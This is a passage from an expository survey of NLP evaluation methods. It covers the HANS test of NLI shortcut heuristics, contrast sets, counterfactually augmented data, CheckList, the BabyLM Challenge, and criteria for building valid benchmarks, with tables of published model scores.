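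Authors would also report accuracy for each linguistic phenomenon. GLUE already had expert-written diagnostic items and scores for each task, but Linzen notes with some disappointment that these got less attention than the overall score. For authors who insist on an overall score, the leaderboard could offer one that rewards a large gain on one phenomenon even if scores on others drop slightly.

Normative tests resemble adversarial ones, which researchers build to make a model fail. The difference is easiest to see in the standard definition of an adversarial example, which Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, give as follows. Take a model $f$ and an input $x$ that it assigns to class $l$. Then look for the nearest input $x'$ that it assigns to some other class $l'$:

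$$\min_{x'} \|x - x'\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x) = l,\; f(x') = l',\; l \neq l'$$

The attacker also needs a change that shouldn't affect the right answer, as when Jia and Liang added irrelevant sentences to SQuAD paragraphs. The definition of an adversarial item includes the model $f$, so a different model yields different adversarial items. A normative item depends only on what the right answer is. Bowman and Dahl object that any imperfect model fails a test made up of its own errors. This objection applies less to normative tests, because the people who write them don't pick items by looking at one model's mistakes.

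The distinction is less clear in practice. Experts naturally choose constructions they expect models to get wrong. *Lost in Inference* classifies HANS, Linzen's main example of a test that exposes a shortcut, as an adversarial dataset.

### Test suites before neural networks

Tests of this kind are older than the benchmarks they are now used to criticize. Belinkov and Glass trace challenge sets, also called test suites, back to work on machine translation around 1990. In 1996, Lehmann and colleagues wrote that such a suite should have systematic coverage, control over the data, both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, and exhaustiveness. They contrasted this with a corpus of ordinary text, whose main advantage is that it reflects how people use language.

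The same year, Cooper and colleagues published a suite of inference problems now known as FraCaS, after the European project that produced it. It covers quantifiers, plurals, pronouns, ellipsis and other topics in semantics. Each problem gives one or more premises and a question, much as later NLI problems do.

Challenge sets then fell out of favor for about two decades. Belinkov and Glass suggest that large-scale scoring of statistical systems displaced them. The Winograd schemas, which Levesque proposed in 2011, were an exception. Each schema is a pair of nearly identical sentences in which a small change switches what a pronoun refers to. In "The councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," the word "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" is replaced with "advocated," it means the demonstrators. GLUE's Winograd task grew out of these schemas.

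By 2018 challenge sets were popular again, especially for NLI and translation. The newer ones usually concentrate on a few phenomena, whereas the suites of the 1990s aimed to cover everything. Handwritten sets typically have a few hundred items, while some generated by programs have more than a million. Templates give their authors close control over the vocabulary, but the sentences sound less natural. Belinkov and Glass caution that, for any challenge set, whether a system should do well on specially chosen cases, and not just on average, depends on what one wants to know.

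Linzen's 2019 article explains why collecting difficult test sentences from real text, instead of inventing them, often doesn't work. A researcher would need automatic parsers to find the sentences, and parsers do worst on exactly the complex sentences the researcher is looking for. Natural sentences also contain clues that let a model answer without using grammar. In "The dogs playing in the neighborhood park bark," a model can find the subject of "bark" because parks don't bark. Even examples from linguistics papers contain such clues. In a well-known test of whether networks can form questions, a program that looked only at the previous word chose correctly, because "who is" is more common in English than "who crying".

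### The HANS test

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test that tries to avoid these problems. They suspected that models fine-tuned on MultiNLI were using three rules of thumb, each a special case of the one above it in the table.

| Heuristic | Rule | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor" |
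| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself | "The doctor near the actor danced" does not entail "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not entail "The artist slept" |

MultiNLI's training set contains few examples that would teach a model to avoid these rules. The lexical overlap rule has 2,158 supporting pairs and 261 contradicting ones, the subsequence rule has 1,274 and 72, and the constituent rule has 1,004 and 58. Of the 261 pairs that contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care." A model could handle those by learning a separate rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule for everything else.

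The 261 exceptions are too rare for a held-out score to reveal the problem, since they make up less than 0.07% of MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs. If the test set has a similar mix, a model that always followed the overlap rule would get about seven items in 10,000 wrong as a result.

For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the heuristic gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. A program filled each template with vocabulary 1,000 times, producing 10,000 items per heuristic and 30,000 in all. The items for the overlap and subsequence heuristics exclude any that also fit a narrower heuristic.

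The team also chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so that a model couldn't reject a sentence like "The book read the student" as absurd without comparing it to the premise. They made sure that the training data covered the relevant grammar as well. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" doesn't entail "The doctor believed the lawyer," but a model can't be expected to learn this from data in which "believe" takes only a simple object. Every such verb therefore appears at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set in each construction the test requires.

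HANS has two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for its sentences. McCoy and colleagues counted a model's answer of neutral or contradiction as non-entailment. Merging those two labels before training gave similar results.

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models on HANS, all trained on MultiNLI. The Decomposable Attention model (DAM) ignores word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN receives a parse tree with each sentence. BERT was the strongest at the time and the only one with large-scale pretraining. Chance accuracy on HANS is 50%.

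| Model | MultiNLI test set | HANS, heuristics right | Overlap wrong | Subsequence wrong | Constituent wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

All four models answered "entailment" almost every time, so BERT was nearly always right on the half of HANS where that was the correct answer and nearly always wrong on the other half. Its average over the whole test, about 55%, hides this split and looks like guessing. This is a good reason for authors to report results by phenomenon, as Linzen requests.

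SPINN's results fit another part of Linzen's argument. It had the lowest MultiNLI score of the four models, so it would have ranked last on a leaderboard. But among the three models without pretraining, it did best on the items where the heuristics give the wrong answer, presumably because it receives a parse of each sentence. The advantage is small, though, and BERT did better than SPINN on two of the three heuristics without being given a parse.

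BERT's accuracy also varied greatly from one construction to another, as these nine of the 15 kinds of item that break a heuristic show.

| Premise | Hypothesis (not entailed) | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| The judge called the lawyer | The lawyer called the judge | 0% |
| The senators were helped by the managers | The senators helped the managers | 0% |
| The actor and the doctor saw the artist | The actor saw the doctor | 39% |
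| The managers heard the secretary resigned | The managers heard the secretary | 2% |
| The managers near the scientist shouted | The scientist shouted | 6% |
| Before the actors presented the doctors arrived | The actors presented the doctors | 10% |
| If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced | The doctor resigned | 50% |
| If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced | The lawyer danced | 0% |
| The lawyers resigned, or the artist slept | The artist slept | 1% |

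In the two rows with the same premise, BERT rejected the clause after "if" about half the time but never rejected the other clause. This suggests that it had learned something about the word "if" but not what a conditional sentence means.

### How people did on HANS

Some of these sentences are hard for people too. In "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived," a reader tends to take "the doctors" as what the actors presented and then has to start again. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave samples of HANS to crowdworkers and to three linguists who knew nothing about the project. The linguists got 97% right, while the crowdworkers got 76%, well below the 92% that Nangia and Bowman reported for MultiNLI.

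The 76% excludes 105 of the 200 participants, whom the team discarded for missing at least one of ten very easy control items. The discarded participants spent about four seconds on each item, compared with nine for the rest. So the average crowdworker would probably have scored lower, and it would be unreasonable to demand a perfect score from a model.

Crowdworkers' errors followed a different pattern from BERT's. They were right on 75% of the entailed items and 77% of the others, so they were not accepting every hypothesis whose words they recognized from the premise. Difficulty alone can't explain BERT's score of 4% on the subsequence items, since a model that guessed would get about half of them right. BERT also did worse on these items than on the constituent items, even though the constituent rule is narrower. McCoy and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that the subsequence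 items may be harder.

### Adding HANS-like examples to the training data

The failures could come from the architecture or from the training data. DAM's architecture is enough to explain its failures on subject-object swaps, because a model that ignores word order can't distinguish "the judge called the lawyer" from its reverse. BERT can make that distinction. Earlier work found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT probably had the grammatical information, but that the MultiNLI training examples hadn't shown it how to use that information for inference.

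They tested this by adding 30,000 new examples to MultiNLI's training set, an increase of about 8%, and retraining each model. The examples were of the same 30 kinds as those in HANS, but none appeared in HANS itself. BERT's accuracy rose to 100% on all six parts of the test, and ESIM's to at least 99%. DAM still got only 26% of the overlap exceptions right. BERT's MultiNLI score rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the held-out test again failed to distinguish between two versions of BERT that behaved very differently.

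A score of 100% after this kind of training could mean that BERT had only memorized the templates. In each of five further experiments, McCoy and colleagues left six kinds of item out of the added examples and tested the retrained models on those. BERT improved on some of them, going from 0% to 100% on subject-object swaps without seeing any in the added data. It did worse on others, falling to 0% on entailed passives, such as inferring "The tourists supported the authors" from "The authors were supported by the tourists," which it had always got right before. The added data still included passives that were not entailments, and BERT seems to have learned from these to reject all passives.

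BERT showed a similar pattern with clauses after words like "unless" and "because". When the added data included neither kind, it scored 100% on the "unless" items, where the clause isn't entailed, and 3% on the "because" items, where it is. It had replaced one crude rule with another, so the 100% was no evidence that it understood "unless".

Averages of BERT's published scores give a fairer picture than its successes or failures alone. On the 15 kinds of item where the heuristics fail, BERT averaged 12% after ordinary training and 56% when the kind being tested was left out of the added training data. On the 15 kinds where the heuristics work, its average fell from 98% to 73%. BERT had learned something that carried over to new constructions, but part of the gain came from answering "non-entailment" more often.

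The team also tested BERT on another group's dataset of comparisons, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. Its accuracy on the non-entailed items rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

These experiments support Linzen's rule against fine-tuning on the benchmark. A perfect HANS score means much less for a model that has trained on HANS's templates than for one that hasn't. The experiments also fit Linzen's explanation that BERT fails because it has no strong tendency to use syntax for inference, though it can do so when the training signal is strong enough. This tendency varies even between fine-tuning runs. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) reports scores on subject-object swaps from 0% to 66%. People seem to use syntax by default, and Linzen thinks it would be difficult to persuade them to ignore it when reading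 a sentence.

### Which proposals researchers took up

Researchers still use HANS. In *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, BERT with standard fine-tuning scores 84.6% on MultiNLI, 52.4% on HANS and 9.5% on the overlap items where the answer is non-entailment. The paper's method raises the last figure to 54.3% and lowers the MultiNLI score by about a point, though the result varied widely over three runs. Reporting these overlap items separately is the kind of breakdown Linzen asked for.

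The proposal for small, standard corpora led to a competition, the BabyLM Challenge, which has run every year since 2023. Linzen is one of its organizers, so the proposal's adoption was not quite independent. Entrants train a language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. They may choose their own text, but the official corpus includes about 29 million words from CHILDES. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports 32 submitted models. That year the organizers limited repetition, usually to about ten passes over the corpus, because children don't hear the same sentences hundreds of times.

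The results count against Linzen's conjecture that transformers might need vastly more text than people do. Some of the 2025 models did about as well as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The strongest baseline, GPT-BERT, is a variation on BERT. Wilcox et al. (2025) similarly conclude from the first competition that models can learn robust linguistic generalizations from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by cognitively plausible means. Despite their grammatical knowledge, the small models still fell short of both Llama and people on GLUE, the set of tasks that started the dispute.

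The multilingual proposal took longer. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. It draws on *BabyBabelLM* (2025), a collection of child-scale corpora in many languages. Entrants train one model on a mixture of the three languages, partly so that organizers can study transfer between them, whereas Linzen wanted separate training for each. Two other projects are closer to Linzen's idea. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a competition for Chinese alone, and *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) presents a model trained only on French, which scored 86.0% on a Quebec French counterpart of BLiMP. By early May, the best scores on the BabyLM leaderboard for tests of this kind were 80.8% for English (from a model in the 100-million-word track), 81.7% for Dutch and 78.6% for Chinese. The four tests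 contain different sentences, so these scores don't show that French is easier to learn.

Adding images has not helped so far. None of the competitors' models trained on both text and images beat the organizers' baselines, and in 2026 the organizers dropped the separate track. This is weak evidence about children's experience of the world, because there were few entries and the supplied image data may have limited their performance.

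The competition departs most from Linzen's rule against fine-tuning on the benchmark. According to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the 2026 evaluation includes BLiMP and several other tests that need no fine-tuning, but it also fine-tunes each model on MultiNLI, the Winograd schemas and five other tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE. Charpentier and colleagues looked into replacing fine-tuning with prompting and found that models of this size couldn't reliably learn a task from a prompt. They cite research suggesting that the necessary mechanism develops only after a model has trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), well beyond the competition's limits. So two of Linzen's proposals, small corpora and few-shot learning, are hard to combine with current methods, although children manage both.

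Developers of large models ended up with the opposite combination. They commonly test models with a few examples in a prompt, which avoids fine-tuning on the benchmark, but they typically pretrain them on trillions of words (*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, 2026). Mueller, Webson and colleagues, including Linzen, have since tested models of this kind on HANS in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023). The 2026 BabyLM evaluation doesn't include HANS, so it can't show whether a model trained on a child-sized amount of text and then fine-tuned on MultiNLI would still confuse the judge with the lawyer.

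## The case for editing test items by hand

HANS's sentences come from templates and differ a lot from MultiNLI's, so a model could score low partly because the material is unfamiliar. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) instead recommend that dataset builders make small edits by hand to some of their own test items, usually so that the right answer changes. They did this for ten existing datasets.

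### Gaps and contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues attribute misleading test scores to systematic gaps, which are kinds of input that belong to a task but hardly ever appear in the dataset. In SNLI, for example, entailed pairs rarely contain the words "sleeping" and "cat". A test set chosen at random from the dataset has the same gaps.

Filling every gap is probably impossible, because language varies in too many ways and even experts can't list everything a dataset lacks. Gardner and colleagues therefore fill in only the area around individual test items. Let $x$ be a test item and let $d$ measure how far apart two inputs are. The local decision boundary around $x$ is the set of all nearby inputs $x'$ with their right answers $y'$:

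$$\{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

A contrast set is any sample from this neighborhood, usually chosen so that the answers differ from the answer to $x$. A model is consistent on a contrast set if it gets every item right. The paper's contrast consistency scores are the percentage of sets on which the model is consistent, counting the original item as part of each set.

Nobody has a good formula for the distance $d$ between two sentences, so the paper leaves it to expert judgment. The dataset's creators list the phenomena they meant to test, then edit items from the test set according to the list. They shouldn't look at a model's answers as they edit, which distinguishes this method from adversarial collection. Developers shouldn't train on contrast sets, since the edits may contain regularities of their own.

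### One edit, step by step

One of the ten datasets tests parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. In the test sentence "They demanded talks with local US commanders," a parser must attach "with" to "talks", since the talks are with the commanders. The editor replaces the words after "with" to give "They demanded talks with great urgency." Now "with" belongs to "demanded", and the editor corrects the parse to match.

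The words "demanded talks with" are the same in both sentences. A parser that has learned to always link "with" to "talks" after these words will get the original right and the edited sentence wrong, while one that always links "with" to "demanded" will do the reverse. Either parser scores 50% on the pair, with zero consistency. An ordinary test set is very unlikely to contain both sentences, so the parser whose rule fit the one it did contain would get full credit.

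Editing items by hand also provides a second rate of agreement between cue and label, which the held-out test in the earlier worked example lacked. If a task has two labels and the cue matches the correct one on 90% of items, reversing the answer to each item without changing the cue lowers that rate to 10%. The model that followed the cue on half the items would score 89% on the originals and 49% on the edited items, while the model that ignored the cue would score 88% on both.

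### Results on ten datasets

For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues took a model at or near the best available, trained it on the ordinary training data and scored it on both the original and the hand-edited test items.

| Dataset | Task | Original test | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Reading comprehension with arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| MC-TACO | Judging plausible times and durations | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |
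| UD English | Attaching prepositional phrases | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| NLVR2 | Checking a sentence against two photos | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| ROPES | Applying a cause-and-effect passage | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| Quoref | Reading comprehension with pronouns | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| BoolQ | Yes/no questions | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MATRES | Ordering two events in time | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| IMDb | Movie-review sentiment | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
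| PERSPECTRUM | Judging whether an argument is for or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |

The datasets use different metrics (accuracy, F1 or exact match), so only comparisons within a row are safe. Every score fell, by between 4.6 and 25.7 points.

Gardner and colleagues compare the parser's 17.3% consistency with its 95.7% score on the Penn Treebank, a standard parsing benchmark. That comparison exaggerates the effect of the edits, because the parser scored only 64.7% on the unedited sentences, which the editor had picked for their ambiguous prepositions. The pattern of errors is more informative. The parser scored 46.0% on the edited sentences and got both sentences right in 17.3% of the 150 pairs, so it got exactly one right in about 76% of them. A parser that ignored the words after the preposition would produce this pattern.

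The edited items could be harder than the originals or have worse labels. To check, team members who had not written the edits answered at least 100 original items and one edit of each for four datasets.

| Dataset | People, original | People, edited | People's drop | Model's drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 | 93.9 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| PERSPECTRUM | 91.5 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 | 88.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
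| ROPES | 76.0 | 73.0 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

The difficulty of the edited items explains almost none of the model's drop on movie reviews, but it might explain nearly half on Quoref. The team didn't test people on DROP, where the model's score fell the most.

Editing test items by hand takes little time compared with building a new dataset. Most edits took one to three minutes, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 items. Movie reviews took longer, about 70 hours for 588 reviews. Each parsing edit took 10 to 15 minutes because few sentences allowed a natural edit.

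### How much consistency adds to accuracy

Consistency is stricter than accuracy because it requires a model to get every item in a set right, so part of the drop between the last two columns of the results table follows from the definition. A model that gets each item right with probability $p$, independently of the others, gets a whole set of $k$ items right with probability $p^k$. At 90% accuracy, it gets all four items right in only 66% of four-item sets. Consistency scores for IMDb and BoolQ aren't comparable, because an IMDb set has two items and a BoolQ set has nearly six on average.

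Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out how consistent a model would be by chance, given its accuracy. Suppose a test has $n$ pairs and the model gives $a$ right answers in total. If those right answers fell at random among the $2n$ items, the probability of exactly $c$ fully correct pairs would be

$$P(c \mid a) = \frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}$$

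The numerator counts the ways to choose the $c$ pairs with both answers right, then the pairs with only one right, and then which of their two items is right. The denominator counts all the ways to place the $a$ right answers. Summing these probabilities over every value up to the model's actual $c$ gives its relative consistency, the chance that an equally accurate model would do no better.

The parser and the ROPES model had nearly the same consistency, 17.3% and 17.6%, but very different relative consistency. The parser's was close to zero, because its average accuracy of 55.3% over originals and edits would give about 31% consistency by chance. The ROPES model averaged 40.1% accuracy, and its relative consistency was 97.8%. A high relative consistency is weaker evidence than a low one because the formula treats all items as equally difficult. If some passages are easier than others, right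 answers will cluster in the same pairs whether or not the model responds properly to the edits.

### Edits by crowdworkers

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had already collected similar edits from crowdworkers, for both training and testing. They asked workers to reverse the sentiment of a movie review while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. For SNLI, workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, and three other people checked each new pair. The whole collection cost $10,778.

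A word-counting classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on other original reviews and 51.0% on revised ones, about the same as guessing. BERT's accuracy dropped much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%. On SNLI, the accuracy of BERT trained on the full dataset fell from 90.4% to 54.3% when workers had rewritten the premise, but only to 74.3% when they had rewritten the hypothesis.

The difference between those two figures probably arises because SNLI's cues are in the hypothesis. An edit breaks the link between a cue and a label only if it changes the label and leaves the cue in place. A network that saw only the hypothesis scored 69.0% on ordinary SNLI pairs but 15.4% on pairs with a new premise, since the unchanged hypothesis still pointed to the old label. On pairs with a new hypothesis it scored 53.2%, well above the 34.6% from always choosing the most common label. Workers rewriting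 a hypothesis seem to have used words typical of the new label, so the cue changed along with the answer.

The revised reviews also had cues of their own. The word-counting classifier, retrained on revised reviews, got 91.2% of other revised reviews right but only 58.3% of the originals. When workers turned a negative review into a positive one, the words they added most often included "great", "good" and "best". Gardner and colleagues had experts edit the same reviews. BERT scored 84.2% on the experts' edits, while a similarly trained BERT scored 88.3% on the crowd workers' edits. This gives some support to Gardner and colleagues' preference for experts.

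Mixing revised items into the training data reduced models' reliance on cues but lowered BERT's score on the ordinary test. BERT trained on 8,300 SNLI pairs that included revised ones scored 64.6% on new premises, against 44.6% for BERT trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On the ordinary test, the model trained on the mixed pairs scored 73.5% and the other 77.8%. Word-counting models trained on mixed reviews stopped treating "horror" as a sign of a bad review and "romantic" as a sign of a good one. BERT trained on mixed reviews also scored higher on Amazon product reviews than BERT trained on ordinary reviews (85.1% against 80.0%), so the benefit extended beyond items edited in the same way.

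### Checklists of abilities

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a different method from software testing. Their CheckList is a grid with rows for abilities such as vocabulary, negation and logic, and columns for three types of test.

| Type of test | Expected result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | A simple item gets the right answer | "The food is not poor" isn't negative |
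| Invariance | An irrelevant change leaves the answer alone | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet |
| Directional | A change moves the answer a known way | Adding "You are lame" doesn't make a tweet more positive |

Invariance and directional tests compare a model's answers before and after a change, so they need no labels and testers can run them on any text they have. For minimum functionality tests, testers usually write a template, such as "I didn't love the food" with slots for the negation, verb and noun, and a program fills in the slots.

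Ribeiro and colleagues tested sentiment products sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon. The products failed 19% to 54% of items like "The food is not poor" and at least 90% of items like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." BERT, fine-tuned on a movie-review dataset, failed 85% of the second kind of item, even though it correctly classified 91.5% of the validation reviews that contained a negation. Another BERT model scored an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD but failed every item of the form "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor?"

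Some failures reflect the setup more than the model's understanding of language. BERT failed on 95% of neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian", but its training data had only examples labeled positive or negative.

The checklist helped people find problems. In five hours, Microsoft's own team used it to find many unknown bugs in a product that it already tested extensively. In a separate study, 18 practitioners each had two hours to test a BERT model on the Quora question task, and most of the benefit came from having a list of what to test. Those who worked unaided found 2.2 significant bugs on average, those with the list of abilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2.

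A CheckList failure rate can't replace a benchmark score, because CheckList's templates, like those in HANS, don't preserve the original dataset's mix of inputs. Contrast sets preserve more of that mix. But CheckList needs no existing test set, and it exposes simple errors that a benchmark's items may never reveal.

### Who chooses the edits

A model's score on a contrast set depends on which edits the experts make. On a sample of 100 DROP edits, the model's F1 was 67.5 where the editors had added a reasoning step, 53.2 where they had inverted part of the question (for instance, by changing "shortest" to "longest"), and 47.3 where they had reordered events. Editors who preferred different edits could have changed the overall score by ten points or more. The choice mattered less on MATRES, where accuracy ranged only from 60.0% to 66.5% across types of edit.

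Gardner and colleagues warn that a contrast set shouldn't introduce new challenges, yet 38% of the sampled DROP edits added reasoning steps to the question. The editors took these steps from patterns in the training data, mostly from questions about American football, and applied them to passages about wars and censuses. The model's score fell less on these edits than on the others, so they account for only a small part of the overall decline, but they show how easily an editor can change the task along with the answer.

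What editors know about model failures may also influence their edits. All ten contrast sets came out after their datasets, when researchers had already published many examples of model errors. The paper acknowledges this and recommends that new datasets include contrast sets from the start. Editors would then not know how models fail on that dataset, though they would still know how models fail in general. Even then, passing a contrast set would prove little, because no editor can cover every input near an item.

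Small edits can also be repetitive. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) argue that minimal edits produce simplistic changes, and they got better training data in some settings by letting a language model rewrite reviews more freely. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) warns that if workers keep changing the same few valid features, a model trained on their edits may learn to use those and neglect others that are just as valid.

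Language models can now spare people much of the work of editing. Gardner and colleagues doubted that a program could reliably edit an example so that its right answer changed, since in most cases the program would already need to be able to do the task. *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025) describes sets of 3,000 examples each, written with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. But models can make editing mistakes that a person wouldn't. In *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), Rezaei and Blanco asked Llama 2 and GPT-4 to add or remove a negation and change nothing else, but the models kept making other changes that preserved the sentence's meaning. Rezaei and Blanco suspect that training for truthfulness made the models less likely to write false statements about the world. *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only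 Cheater?* (2024) avoids generated text by searching existing multiple-choice questions for contrasting ones.

### Large language models on contrast sets

Evaluators of prompted models quickly adopted contrast sets. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) used them to measure robustness, and *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024), a set of tests for the EU's AI Act, includes the contrast sets for BoolQ and IMDb.

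Early scores were low. For *CONDAQA* (2022), a reading test about negation, crowdworkers edited Wikipedia passages by paraphrasing the negation, changing what it applied to, or removing it. OpenAI's InstructGPT, reasoning step by step, got 66.3% of the questions right, but it was right on all versions of a passage only 27.3% of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have been right on all four versions about 19% of the time. A smaller model fine-tuned on the dataset got 73.3% of the questions right and was right on all versions 42.2% of the time.

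Contrast sets can also become too easy once a model trains on them. Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, tested BERT and RoBERTa on two negation datasets derived from SNLI. Models fine-tuned on those datasets' own training items reached over 99% accuracy on several parts of the tests, which was too high to distinguish one model from another. Tan and Blanco trained the models on ordinary SNLI instead, as Gardner and colleagues advise.

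Some recent models have earned perfect scores without such training. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) uses pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, to test whether a system can distinguish a misogynistic slur from a sentence that quotes or condemns one. Older classifiers got both sentences in a pair right at most 82% of the time, while a leading language model got all 416 items right. The items are clean and templated, so real posts would probably be harder. The paper also treats the perfect score as evidence that its labels are correct, which makes the score less useful as an independent measure of the model.

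*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, April 2026) found larger gaps. Gu and Chen wrote 350 logic questions and four variations of each, and counted a model as consistent on a question only if it got all five versions right. Most variations keep the answer the same, but the one closest to a contrast-set edit adds a negation that reverses it, changing "Is the ground wet?" to "Is the ground not wet?"

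| Model | Original question | Original and reversed version | All five versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 94.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 94.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 92.3% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 96.9% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 98.6% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 99.1% | 96.9% |

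The strictness of the measure explains little of GPT-5.4-mini's result, since a model with 98.9% accuracy and independent errors would be consistent about 95% of the time. The model did worst when a rule such as "if it is raining, the ground is wet" became "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". It got both versions right only 72.4% of the time, so the reversed answer was not the main difficulty.

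With more reasoning, GPT-5.4's consistency rose from 50% to 94% on stacked negations but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". It fell because the model answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250, and all of those answers were wrong under Gu and Chen's labels.

Gu and Chen didn't test people on the questions. One question uses three negations to ask whether cats are mammals, and many competent speakers would get it wrong.

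## The case for repairing same-distribution benchmarks

Doubtful labels and too few items can spoil any test, whatever distribution its items come from. Bowman and Dahl think such faults are the real problem with benchmarks. They agree with Linzen that high-scoring systems fail simple tests of the skills that leaderboards focus on, and they call benchmarking in this field "broken". But they want researchers to build better in-distribution benchmarks, not test sets chosen to make current models fail. They argue that such sets guarantee low scores but obscure the abilities that a benchmark should measure.

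Bowman and Dahl's goal also differs from Linzen's. They want a machine that reliably understands everyday text for one well-defined task, in one language variety and subject area. Anyone with that goal can collect as much training data as it takes, so Bowman and Dahl set aside data efficiency and few-shot learning, which Linzen wants to reward. They propose four criteria for benchmarks, and in 2021 they believed that no benchmark for a difficult, broad task met all four.

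### Validity

A clearly higher score on a benchmark should be strong evidence that one system is better at the task than another. For that to hold, the items must at least cover the full range of words and constructions in the domain and test every ability the task requires. They must also be free enough of artifacts that no system can get near human scores by exploiting them.

A clear gain on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task and domain. Bowman and Dahl know of no simple way to establish that a benchmark is valid, but the obvious check is to test the same models on items created by a different process. That is an out-of-distribution test, so their position is closer to Linzen's than it first appears.

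None of the usual sources of test items guarantees validity. Real search queries reflect what users think a search engine can answer. Crowdworkers given simple instructions tend to write repetitive, easy items.

Linzen would have experts design the test data. Bowman and Dahl object that this gives researchers fine control over the data used to evaluate their own systems. Researchers may unintentionally concentrate on phenomena their field already studies. That does no harm in a diagnostic set like FraCaS, but a general benchmark influences what people work on next, so problems nobody has noticed would stay unnoticed. HANS, for example, targets three heuristics its authors already suspected models of using.

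Bowman and Dahl would rather have experts improve what crowdworkers write. They consider contrast sets a promising example. Another is OCNLI, a Chinese NLI dataset whose builders paid workers bonuses for avoiding overused words and constructions.

### Reliable labels

Some labels are wrong because an annotator was careless, and others because the instructions were vague. Extra annotators and pilot studies can mostly fix these problems. Reasonable disagreement is harder to deal with. Most speakers of US English would say that "Ed ate a burrito" does not entail "Ed ate a sandwich", but some regulators have argued that it does. Bowman and Dahl cite a 2019 study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who found significant ambiguity in 20% of examples across several NLI datasets.

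Ambiguous items can make a model look superhuman. Training can teach the model which reading annotators usually prefer, so it may match the majority answer more often than any one person does. Benchmark builders can discard such items or ask models to predict how annotators' answers split, though the second option requires many more labels per item.

This problem now limits what MultiNLI can measure. *Lost in Inference* examined 40 items that Llama 3.1 405B, a large 2024 model, was marked wrong on, and found some room for interpretation in every one. For one item, 31 of 100 annotators had chosen the model's answer.

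### Statistical power

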